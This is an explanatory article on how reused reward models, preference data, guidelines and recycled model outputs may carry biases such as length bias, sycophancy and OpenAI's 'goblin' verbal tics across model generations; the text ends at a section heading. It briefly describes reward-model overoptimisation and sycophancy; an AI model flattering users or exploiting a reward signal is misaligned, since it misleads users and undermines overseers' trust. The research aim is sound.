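# Do reused reward models and preference data pass biases from one AI model generation to the next?

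## How preferences are turned into training, and what can be handed on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Labellers compare pairs of answers, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and others have used it since, and AI systems now do part of the judging.

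Developers release their models in series, and the material used to make one model is often still available when work on the next begins. Good comparisons can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to collect, so developers have a reason to reuse them, along with the reward model, text that earlier models wrote and the instructions that labellers followed. The next model may inherit a flaw in any of these, and how likely that is depends a good deal on which part of the training the flaw affects.

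### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with a pretrained model, or base model, which is a language model that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes an objective mismatch between pretraining, which rewards a model for capturing the statistics of text, and users, who want help with particular tasks. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, names Bush, gives his dates in office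 and stops.

Much of that change comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but on much more selective text. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples at this stage, most of them from human writers. In 2024, Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly generated by a mix of models that included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. New models therefore often learn to imitate the answers of older models, sometimes including a competitor's.

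Imitation is limited because it copies good answers without any account of what makes them good. Nobody can write a formula for a funny reply, but most people can pick the funnier of two, and the next stages of training rely on such comparisons.

### From comparisons to a score

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. The label is relative, so the labeller picks the less wrong answer even when both are wrong. Anthropic's early labelling interface offered an eight-point scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but training used only which side of the middle the labeller had chosen. Before labelling starts, the developer and the firm that supplies the labellers settle on annotation guidelines, which Lambert describes as intricate and full of corner cases and priorities. He leaves open whether professional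 labellers follow those guidelines or their own values.

A reward model turns the resulting preference dataset into a score for any answer at all, including answers that nobody has compared. Its builders usually take a language model, often the one that has just come out of supervised fine-tuning, and attach a small output layer that produces a single number. They then fit that number to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise choice. In the form that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give it, with R for the score:

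$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(R(B) - R(A))}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about a 73% chance that A is preferred. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's choice. It is about 0.31 if that choice scored one point higher than the other answer, and about 1.31 if it scored one point lower. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes neither the predictions nor the penalties.

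The formula does not include the labeller's reasons. Suppose labellers choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time. The best fit then gives the longer answer one extra point, and the reward model will keep adding points for length even when the extra length is padding. This is a reward-model bias, a tendency to score some feature apart from the quality that the score is supposed to measure. A reward model may also favour agreement with the user, which produces sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy.

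### From a score to a new model

The last stage trains the policy, the language model that is learning to earn a high reward. The policy writes answers to a set of prompts (InstructGPT used about 31,000), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more likely. A reward model is only one possible source of reward. A program can check answers in mathematics or code, and a developer may add signals for tone or personality. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because hard training on an imperfect score leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

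In its ideal form this stage has an exact solution. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write it, for an answer y to a prompt x, as

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) \, \exp(\beta \cdot R(x,y))$$

Here π is the probability that a model gives the answer, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The new model's probability of an answer is proportional to the base model's probability times exp(β·reward).

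The formula holds because training maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. This objective can be rearranged as a constant minus 1/β times the divergence between the new model and the distribution on the right-hand side of the formula. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when the new model matches that distribution.

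The number β sets how strongly the reward counts against the pull of the base model. At β = 0 the new model is the base model, and as β grows the highest-scoring answers crowd out everything else. (Lambert derives the same result with 1/β in the exponent, because his β is the weight of the penalty. A large β in his notation means a cautious policy.)

Suppose a base model gives a plain answer ten times as often as a flattering one, and the reward model scores the flattering answer one point higher. With β = 1, the odds of the plain answer fall from 10 to 1 to about 3.7 to 1. With β = 3, the flattering answer becomes about twice as likely as the plain one.

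In this product, a reward model that overrates a feature by a fixed amount multiplies the odds of that feature by the same factor, whichever base model a developer applies it to. The base model's own leanings also remain, and they show in the output unless the reward outweighs them. Real training only approximates the formula, and a reward model may misjudge answers unlike those it learned from, especially when the policy is newer than the reward model. The "base" in the formula is in practice whatever checkpoint reinforcement learning starts from. In the pipeline that Wolf and colleagues describe, that is the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the first factor already includes any quirk in the imitated answers.

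Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, with both measured against the starting model. DPO inverts the formula above, so the policy contains an implicit reward, and a bias in the pairs can reach the model even though there is no reward model to store or reuse.

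In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. The policy's weights don't change. If the developer instead fine-tunes the policy on the winning answers, the procedure becomes rejection sampling. Those answers are ordinary text that reflects the reward model's preferences, and they can be reused after the reward model is no longer in use.

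### The four carriers

A carrier is anything a developer hands from one model's training to the next and that could transmit a trait. There are four to track, and they enter training at different points.

- Annotation guidelines enter first, before any label exists. A developer could delete its old data and its old reward models, commission everything afresh, and still get much the same preferences back because the labellers worked from the same document. Guidelines transmit only what somebody thought to write down, though, and Lambert notes that problems such as sycophancy often lie outside the labelling criteria.
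- Preference data enters where the reward model learns its scores, or at policy training if the developer uses DPO. It ages. Comparisons work best on answers from the current family of models, as different models write differently, which gives developers a reason to collect new pairs as well as to keep the old ones.
- Reward-model weights enter at policy training, where they supply the score directly. They also decide which answers survive best-of-N selection or rejection sampling.
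- Recycled model outputs enter in two places: as answers to imitate in supervised fine-tuning, and as the candidates in preference pairs. They need not come from the developer's own models. For the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 models, two teams independently built pairs in which the preferred answer came from Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

How much one model generation passes to the next depends partly on the trainer's choices. Wolf and colleagues, who study repeated rounds of RLHF on a single small model, list the options. In each round, the trainer can keep only the newest comparisons, pool all of them, or draw a sample from every round. The trainer can use the latest reward model alone or average it with its predecessors. The policy can restart from the fine-tuned checkpoint or continue from where the last round ended. A company has the same options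 between releases, but outsiders seldom learn which ones it chose. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, observed that finished language models get heavy scrutiny, while developers had historically neither released nor rigorously evaluated their reward models.

### What counts as a family trait

A family trait is a behaviour that recurs across a developer's successive models because of something those models share. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually clear case. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced much of this to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. It also found many of the same words in the supervised fine-tuning data of GPT-5.5, which never launched with that option.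 Other developers had no such signal in their pipelines, and the explanation doesn't require them to have had one.

Lambert traces both long-windedness and sycophancy to the people who compare answers, so every developer that uses such comparisons is exposed to them. If all the large developers' models are sycophantic, three sycophantic releases in a row from one developer are weak evidence of inheritance, since each could have learned it separately. Better evidence would be a form or degree of sycophancy that stays stable within one model family and differs from that of other families, or sycophancy that goes away once the developer removes a particular carrier, such as a reused reward model or preference dataset.

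A bias shared by several releases can also come from a pretrained model they have in common, which is not one of the four carriers. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, that scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favored variants of "Freedom". Developers also train on each other's outputs, so a quirk that began in one model family can turn up in another, making a real case of transmission look like something all models do.

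The findings so far support three views. The first is that reused reward models and preference data carry biases forward, so a flaw in either will tend to show up in later generations until somebody removes it. The second is that biases come from the pretrained model or from labellers' tastes, and would return even if a developer discarded the old reward models and preference data. The third is that regular renewal, through fresh comparisons, retrained reward models and deliberate correction, weakens biases and sometimes reverses them. Few researchers have argued for any of these views as a general claim about model families; they have mostly studied a single mechanism or incident. The views differ mainly on whether good dispositions, such as honesty, pass on as reliably as flaws do, and whether a bias found in one version is a reason to expect it in the next.

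## What developers carry over from one model to the next

Meta described its preference data in some detail for Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the Allen Institute for AI releases most of what goes into its Tülu and Olmo models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their training material. The best evidence on reuse therefore comes from open developers, whose practices may differ from those of the companies with the most users.

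In that evidence, developers reuse old labels and reward models less often than their cost would suggest. They much more often reuse prompts, answers written by earlier models and the procedure for judging answers. Each of these can pass on different biases.

### Llama: a growing pool of labels

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta trained the reward models for its chat models on about 2.9 million comparisons. Meta's own labellers made 1,418,091 of them, and the rest came from public datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset supplied 122,387 comparisons for helpfulness and 43,966 for harmlessness. Another 176,625 came from OpenAI's work on summarisation, 13,333 from its web-browsing model WebGPT, and just over a million from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Two smaller sets made up the remainder.

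Meta planned to use the public data only until its own labels arrived. It kept the older data because it saw no sign that they hurt performance and hoped the variety would make the reward models harder to exploit. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the safety model on all of its own safety comparisons and all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with helpfulness data making up a tenth of the mix. The safety scores for Meta's chat models therefore partly reflected what Anthropic's labellers considered harmful.

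The safety model learned those judgements well. It predicted the labellers' choice in 74.7% of Anthropic's harmlessness test pairs, compared with 64.5% of Meta's safety pairs. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Meta's test set included many near-ties, which are harder to predict. On Meta pairs where the labeller had rated one answer "significantly better", the model's accuracy was 94.3%.

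Meta's finding that the public data did no harm does not rule out inherited bias, because Meta judged its reward models mainly by how often they predicted held-out human choices. If Anthropic's and Meta's labellers both lean towards longer answers, a reward model that learned this preference from one group will predict the other group's choices better, so the bias will not show up as a problem in the accuracy figures.

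In addition to the old data, Meta collected new labels every week on answers from its latest chat models, to keep the reward models accurate on those answers. It retrained the reward models as the batches came in and produced five versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta built the reward models from the weights of chat models so that they would have the same knowledge, but this meant they could also inherit the chat models' habits.

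Up to V3, Meta fine-tuned each version of its model on the best-scoring answers from the version just before. V3 was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines, so Meta added the top answers from all earlier versions to the fine-tuning data. *Llama 2* reports a considerable improvement but gives no figures. Reuse brought back a lost skill here, but it could equally bring back whatever the earlier reward models had overrated, because their scores determined which answers were reused.

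Only the 70-billion-parameter model went through this selection. The smaller Llama 2 chat models learned from its selected answers, so the same reward models shaped every size. A quirk that appears in both the small and large models is therefore closer to one observation than to two independent ones.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta repeated the process over six rounds for its next series. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but ran DPO mainly on the newest batches, whose answers were most like those of the model in training. If the six batches had been the same size, the first would have made up a sixth of the reward model's data in the final round and little or none of the DPO data.

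Those older labels could still reach the final model through supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, Meta had the latest chat model write between 10 and 30 answers and used the reward model to choose one as the training example. Meta also counted a fine-tuning example as high quality if its reward-model score fell in the top quarter or if a Llama 3 checkpoint gave it the highest possible rating. The two methods often disagreed, so a preference found only in the reward model could still affect which examples qualified.

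It is less clear how far back the pool went. "All the preference data that is available" could include the 1.4 million comparisons from Llama 2, or only those from the six rounds. Meta's breakdown for Llama 3 covers comparisons the company collected internally (82% of them general English) and lists no public datasets, which suggests that Meta had stopped using HH-RLHF and the others. The breakdown gives shares but no totals, so it doesn't show whether Meta's own older labels were still included.

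### Tülu and Olmo: old prompts, new labels

The Allen Institute's record looks quite different. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the institute compared training on existing preference datasets as they stood with keeping only the prompts and generating new answers and labels. One was UltraFeedback, a public dataset released in 2023 with about 64,000 prompts, four answers to each from different models, and ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4. The others were NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and a dataset called MultiPref. The regenerated data produced better models than the originals.

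The Allen Institute reused 41,635 UltraFeedback prompts for Tülu 3, after removing material that overlapped with a benchmark. It left HelpSteer2 out of the final mix. The full collection held 354,192 preference pairs, of which the 8B model used 271,409 and the 70B model 334,302. About a third of the pairs reused prompts from supervised fine-tuning. Prompts the model had not yet seen gave slightly better results than reused ones, but a mixture of the two did best. Recombining the four answers to each UltraFeedback prompt to make more pairs did not improve results.

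The labelling procedure itself came from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, four models write an answer, and an AI judge rates every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating becomes the preferred one, and a lower-rated answer becomes the rejected one. The Allen Institute updated the pool of answering models, for example by replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and used GPT-4o as the judge.

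Labels of this kind are cheap. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o's judgements for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000. At that price, developers have much less reason to keep old labels than they have with human comparisons, and the prompts are more worth saving than the labels. The paper also proposes a recipe that needs no judge, in which a small model writes every preferred answer and an even smaller one writes every rejected answer.

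A developer that uses an AI judge to label its data takes on the judge's preferences. Tülu 3 compared five judges by having each label the same 10,000 prompts and answers, then training a model on each set of labels. The resulting models averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 on the Allen Institute's benchmarks. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored slightly higher than the others, and the one trained on labels from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was almost level with it. These results don't establish that the choice of judge hardly matters, because the benchmarks measured the models' skills, and two judges with the same bias toward confident or wordy answers would also produce similar scores.

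*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the preference data for OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's next series trained from scratch. The answers in that data came from OLMo 2's own checkpoints and from other models, including GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 2, two of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models and two of the Allen Institute's older Tülu 2 models. The data for both the 7B and 13B models also included 19,890 instruction-following prompts from Tülu 3. Tülu 3 was built on Llama and OLMo 2 on the Allen Institute's own pretrained models, so a bias that they share could have come through the prompts or the judging procedure as easily as through pretraining.

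Olmo 3, released in late 2025, is the most recent well-documented case. Its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, was trained on 200,000 preference pairs, and its general chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, on 259,922. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the UltraFeedback prompts came through the OLMo 2 preference dataset, with 32,778 used for the reasoning model and 22,303 for the chat model. Those prompts had already been used for several models, each time with different answers. Most of the new pairs followed the judge-free recipe, with the large and small Qwen3 models writing the two answers.

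The Allen Institute also tried updating the preference data for its chat model. It kept the judging procedure from Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, but replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1 and used more recent models to write the answers. The models trained on the new data were no better than those trained on the old OLMo 2 dataset, and in some cases worse. The Allen Institute suspects that the newer answering models were all so good that the preferred and rejected answers barely differed. It then made sure that the pool always included weaker models, and rejected the worst answer instead of a random lower-rated one. The revised dataset gave clearly better results than the old one.

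So better inputs don't guarantee better preference data, and a developer that runs into this problem may well keep its old dataset. The Allen Institute had the budget and patience to find out what was wrong, but a team facing a release deadline might not.

Meta trained reward models directly on Anthropic's HH-RLHF labels, including any errors in them, whereas by the time of Olmo 3, UltraFeedback mainly supplied prompts. Prompts can still skew a model, since they determine which situations the training covers, but they can't teach it to favour flattery or length until someone adds answers and labels. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute also took user prompts, but not votes, from Search Arena, an offshoot of the public voting site Chatbot Arena. It used the prompts as search questions and had a GPT-5 agent produce the worked examples.

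Even completely new labels can teach a model an old bias, such as a preference for longer answers. The Allen Institute found that its GPT judge tended to favour longer answers. The pairs it made without a judge had the same bias, because larger models write more than smaller ones. For the conversational part of the data, it therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. The chat model trained on the filtered data wrote much shorter answers and scored lower on some mathematics benchmarks, but the Allen Institute's own testers almost always preferred it.

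### Answers borrowed from other models

Imitation data passes between developers more freely than preference labels do. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3's reasoning model on about 2.3 million supervised fine-tuning examples, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 generated much of the reasoning in them. For the chat model, it built on its OLMo 2 data mixture and had GPT-4.1 rewrite older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the new answers still came from an OpenAI model.

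The Allen Institute's filters give some idea of which traits it expected to inherit. It removed examples that mentioned other developers, and examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values or contained too many Chinese characters. Before training the 32B model, it also removed answers in which the model claimed to be something other than Olmo. A search or a simple classifier can catch these traits, but no particular words mark a habit of agreeing with the user or of sounding surer than the evidence allows.

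Preference training depends on the difference between the two answers in each pair. The Allen Institute tested this by giving one development version of Olmo 3 more supervised training on Qwen3 32B's answers, which lowered its benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5. When the institute instead used the same answers as the preferred half of preference pairs, with Qwen3 0.6B's answers as the rejected half, the average rose to 72.9. The institute thinks the answers were no longer good enough to imitate but were still useful when contrasted with another model's. If so, a mannerism that both Qwen models share should largely cancel out, because it appears in both answers. Traits that grow with model size, such as answer length, don't cancel out.

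A model can also start from another model's weights without keeping all of its traits. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 Instruct on top of the fine-tuned reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers. This starting point raised the chat model's average from 44.5 to 47.8 on a set of benchmarks, and the chat model still gave short answers without the reasoning format. Training on two million examples in a different style was enough to overwrite this visible habit. This result is weak evidence about subtler habits, which the new examples may share.

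A new model can learn from an older model's writing during pretraining, which makes it harder to tell whether a bias came from feedback or from pretraining. To teach Olmo 3's base model to handle long documents, the Allen Institute inserted synthetic exercises written by an earlier chat model, OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, into scientific papers. Papers with these insertions made up about 16% of the tokens in that stage of training, although most of the text in them was still the papers' own. OLMo 2 Instruct had already gone through preference training, so a bias in the Olmo 3 base model, which had not yet had any preference training of its own, could in principle have started in OLMo 2's feedback. The exercises were mostly counting and rewriting tasks, so any such effect is probably small.

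### Less work for the learned reward model

Many recent reinforcement learning runs use a program to check answers and assign rewards. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 trained on 104,869 prompts in reinforcement learning. About 80% involved mathematics, code or precise instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The other 20% were general conversation, where Qwen3 32B scored each answer between 0 and 1. For the chat version, conversation made up 29% of 171,950 prompts.

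None of these scores come from a reward model trained on preference pairs. For OLMo 2, the Allen Institute still trained such a model, but used it to initialise the value network, which estimates how much reward an unfinished answer is likely to earn. The rewards at that stage came from checkable answers. A reward model's biases should matter much less in this role, because the value network keeps learning from those rewards.

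Preferences still enter training through the judge and through DPO, which in Olmo 3 precedes reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute found that it couldn't do without them. When it trained a version of the model only on instructions that a program can check, scores rose on instruction-following but fell on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark with an AI judge. Adding the other tasks, including the judged conversations, kept both scores high. A company that replaces its reward model with checkable rewards and a judge can therefore still pass on biases through the judge model and the prompt that tells it what to look for. Both are easy to reuse because they are files.

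Olmo 3.1 Think 32B is an unusually clear case of one version inheriting from another. The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 Think 32B after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the same run on the same data to 2,300 steps and released the result as version 3.1. The rewards hadn't changed, so any behaviour they overrated was reinforced for about three times as many steps. Scores on IFBench, a test of precise instruction-following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The AlpacaEval score fell from 78.6 after DPO to 74.2 in the first release and 69.1 in version 3.1. The drop could be a mild case of overoptimisation on the checkable tasks, or reinforcement learning could have weakened a style that DPO had taught and that AlpacaEval's judge favours. Either way, several measures moved in a consistent direction between the two versions, as one would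 expect when the reward signal stays the same.

The Allen Institute also left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, as several other developers now do, and saw no overoptimisation from this change. Without the penalty, how far the policy moves depends largely on how long training runs.

Developers still use learned reward models, and public ones are easy to reuse because anyone can download the weights. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues examined five of them in *One Bias After Another* (2026). Three came from the same training pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, applied to one Llama model and two Qwen models of different sizes. To test for length bias, the researchers paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct ones, some concise and some padded to almost three times the length. An older reward model favoured the padded correct answers. Several newer ones, whose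 makers had curated their data to remove the preference for length, had overcorrected and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Developers who switched from the older model to one of these would have replaced a bias towards long answers with a bias towards short ones.

The documented record for the model families with open reports looks like this:

| Model family | Carried over | Renewed | Source |
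|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Public preference data, including Anthropic's; after V3, the best answers from all earlier versions | Weekly labels on the latest models' answers; reward models | *Llama 2* |
| Llama 3 (2024) | All available preference data, for the reward model | Labels in each of six rounds; DPO used mainly the newest | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | UltraFeedback prompts and rating procedure; prompts from fine-tuning | Answers, labels and most of the answering models | *Tulu 3* |
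| OLMo 2 (2025) | Tülu 3 instruction-following prompts | Pretrained model; answers from its own checkpoints and outside models | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Some OLMo 2 preference prompts; OLMo 2 fine-tuning mixture; exercises written by OLMo 2 | Preferred and rejected answers; AI judge; length filter | *Olmo 3* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | One training pipeline for several reward models | Underlying language model | Fein and colleagues |

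### Guidelines change their wording more than their aims

Meta used similar labelling schemes for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Llama 2's labellers chose the better of two answers and then rated how much better it was on a four-point scale, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. For Llama 3, Meta kept a four-point scale but renamed the lowest rating "marginally better". It also let labellers edit the winning answer to improve it, so some prompts had three ranked answers.

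Meta made a larger change in how it used the ratings. For Llama 2, it trained the reward models to leave a wider gap between answers when the labeller's preference was strong. For Llama 3, it discarded every pair in the two weakest categories of preference. Personal taste has the most influence on close calls. In *Llama 2*, Meta attributes the difficulty of such pairs to subjectivity and small details, and its helpfulness model predicted the labeller's choice only 54.7% of the time on the closest ones. Dropping them may remove some of the labellers' idiosyncrasies along with the noise, though labellers can also strongly prefer an answer for its length or tone.

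A developer can also impose its view after the labelling. Meta excluded every Llama 2 safety comparison in which the labeller had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer answer. A rule like that also applies to the comparisons that later groups of labellers produce.

Published documents from the closed laboratories show a similar mixture of continuity and change. For InstructGPT, OpenAI kept the same three criteria throughout the project but changed their priority, telling labellers to put helpfulness first when they made training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and it has revised the document several times since. The February 2025 version is several times as long as the first, but both use a chain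 of command to settle whose instructions win when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things.

Anthropic's constitution serves a related purpose, because Anthropic's models judge and revise answers against it. The version published in 2023 was a list of short principles, some of which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a long document that explains the reasons behind its priorities. Both versions aim for a helpful and honest assistant that avoids causing harm.

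Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, found the same continuity across companies. He surveyed three years of documents on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. All the developers described their aims in terms of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, and in his view the field had not moved beyond a framework that Anthropic researchers set out in 2021. He also found that developers rarely explain which aim takes priority when they conflict. Guidelines this general can stay the same for years while developers make the decisions that matter for bias, such as how much agreement counts as helpful, in unpublished instructions.

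### What the closed laboratories leave out

Chalkidis asked ten questions about each set of documents, including how the developer chose its annotators, how much preference data it collected, whether it filtered the data and whether it published them. The documents mostly described the labelling task clearly, but gave little information about who the annotators were, how they were trained, the prompts or the filtering. In recent work, developers had stopped disclosing how they collect human feedback. For the first Claude model, he had to rely on two earlier Anthropic research papers because Anthropic had published nothing else on its training. He lists no documentation for Gemini 2.

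None of the ten questions covers whether a developer reused preference data or a reward model from an earlier release, so even complete answers would leave this unclear. Outsiders can't tell from the published documents how many of the preference comparisons used to train GPT-5 were collected for GPT-4, whether successive Claude models share a reward model, or how long Google keeps using a batch of labels.

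Reuse at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is still likely, because they release models only months apart and human comparisons are expensive. But the open developers had the same incentives and responded to them differently. Meta pooled its labels, while the Allen Institute kept the prompts and bought new judgements. Either pattern would fit what little is public about the other three companies. Pooled labels would keep an old labelling error in the training data for years. New judgements from the same judge would remove the error if it came from a particular batch, but reproduce it if it came from the judge.

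OpenAI's explanation of its models' goblin metaphors is the most detailed account of carry-over that a closed laboratory has given. It covers one verbal habit, which OpenAI could trace only because it could search both the reward signal and the fine-tuning data.

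## The view that reused feedback carries biases forward

On this view, a bias passes from one model to the next because developers reuse the reward models and preference data that produced it. If a reward model overrates some feature of answers, and a developer reuses that reward model or trains on answers it selected, the next model should show the same bias even if nobody intended it. The formula for reward training gives some reason to expect this, even without evidence about particular models.

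### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a stock phrase appears in 10% of a base model's answers, and that the reward model adds 0.5 points to any answer containing it, all else being equal. Let β, the weight of the reward, be 2. The rescaling factor in the ideal formula for reward training cancels out of the odds, which leaves:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = e^{\beta b} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{base}}}{1-p_{\text{base}}}$$

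Here p is the share of answers that contain the phrase and b is the bonus. Since βb = 1, training multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. The odds rise from 0.11 (1 to 9) in the base model to 0.30, so the phrase now appears in 23% of answers.

The same bonus gives quite different results on other base models:

| Starting model (illustrative) | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
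| Original base | 10% | 23% |
| New base that rarely uses the phrase | 2% | 5% |
| New base that has learned from the earlier model's answers | 23% | 45% |
| Same as the row above, but with an unbiased reward model | 23% | 23% |

The reward model more than doubled the phrase's frequency even on the base at 2%, and would do so again on the next base. A developer that moved to the 2% base might think the problem had gone away, because the phrase fell from 23% of answers to 5%.

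If each generation learns from the answers of the one before, the bias compounds. With the same reward model, the phrase's rate rises from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69% and 86% over four rounds. Two rounds with β = 2 have the same effect on the phrase as one round with β = 4. The penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point doesn't prevent this, because that starting point moves with each generation.

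Developers are most likely to overlook the case in the last row of the table. Replacing the reward model stops the phrase from spreading further, but the phrase stays at 23% because the new base model has already learned it from recycled answers.

Real cases should usually be milder, because a new model rarely learns only from its predecessor. If half of its examples came from the earlier model, which uses the phrase 23% of the time, and half from writers who use it 2% of the time, it would start near 13% and end near 28%. The example also assumes that the bonus stays at 0.5 however common the phrase becomes. Labellers who see it in every second answer may start marking it down, but that would only help if the developer collected new labels.

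### OpenAI's goblins, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The creature metaphors in OpenAI's models seem to show something like this across releases. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the conversation needs. Identifying one takes repeated observations in comparable contexts, so a tic is easy to miss early on, when a single "little goblin" in an answer looks like a joke.

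OpenAI first counted creature words in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and the company was already checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. OpenAI gives no absolute rates and says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

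The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and OpenAI looked into where the words were coming from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality. When they chose the one called "Nerdy", the model received a system prompt, a standing instruction given before the conversation, to be a playful, nerdy mentor and to undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy conversations produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy conversations as in the rest of ChatGPT.

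OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, but OpenAI did not publish how much higher.

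The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it could not directly explain the third of goblin mentions that came from other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without that prompt. As the words became more common with the prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same relative proportion.

The ideal formula does not predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. A bonus that exists only for Nerdy prompts should not change the answers to other prompts. In practice, the same weights produce all the answers, so training that changes the model's behaviour on some prompts can change it on others. A reward for a small fraction of conversations can therefore affect the whole product, which the worked example above does not account for.

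With GPT-5.5, a problem with one feature became a problem across generations. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after GPT-5.4 had launched, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then used fewer creature words. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even without a Nerdy option. GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data contained many creature words, and further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

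By then it was too late to correct the training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, told GPT-5.5 never to talk about these or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Wired reported the instruction on a Tuesday in late April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). The explanation includes a command for launching Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back, so the habit was evidently still in the model's weights and the prompt was suppressing it.

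### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

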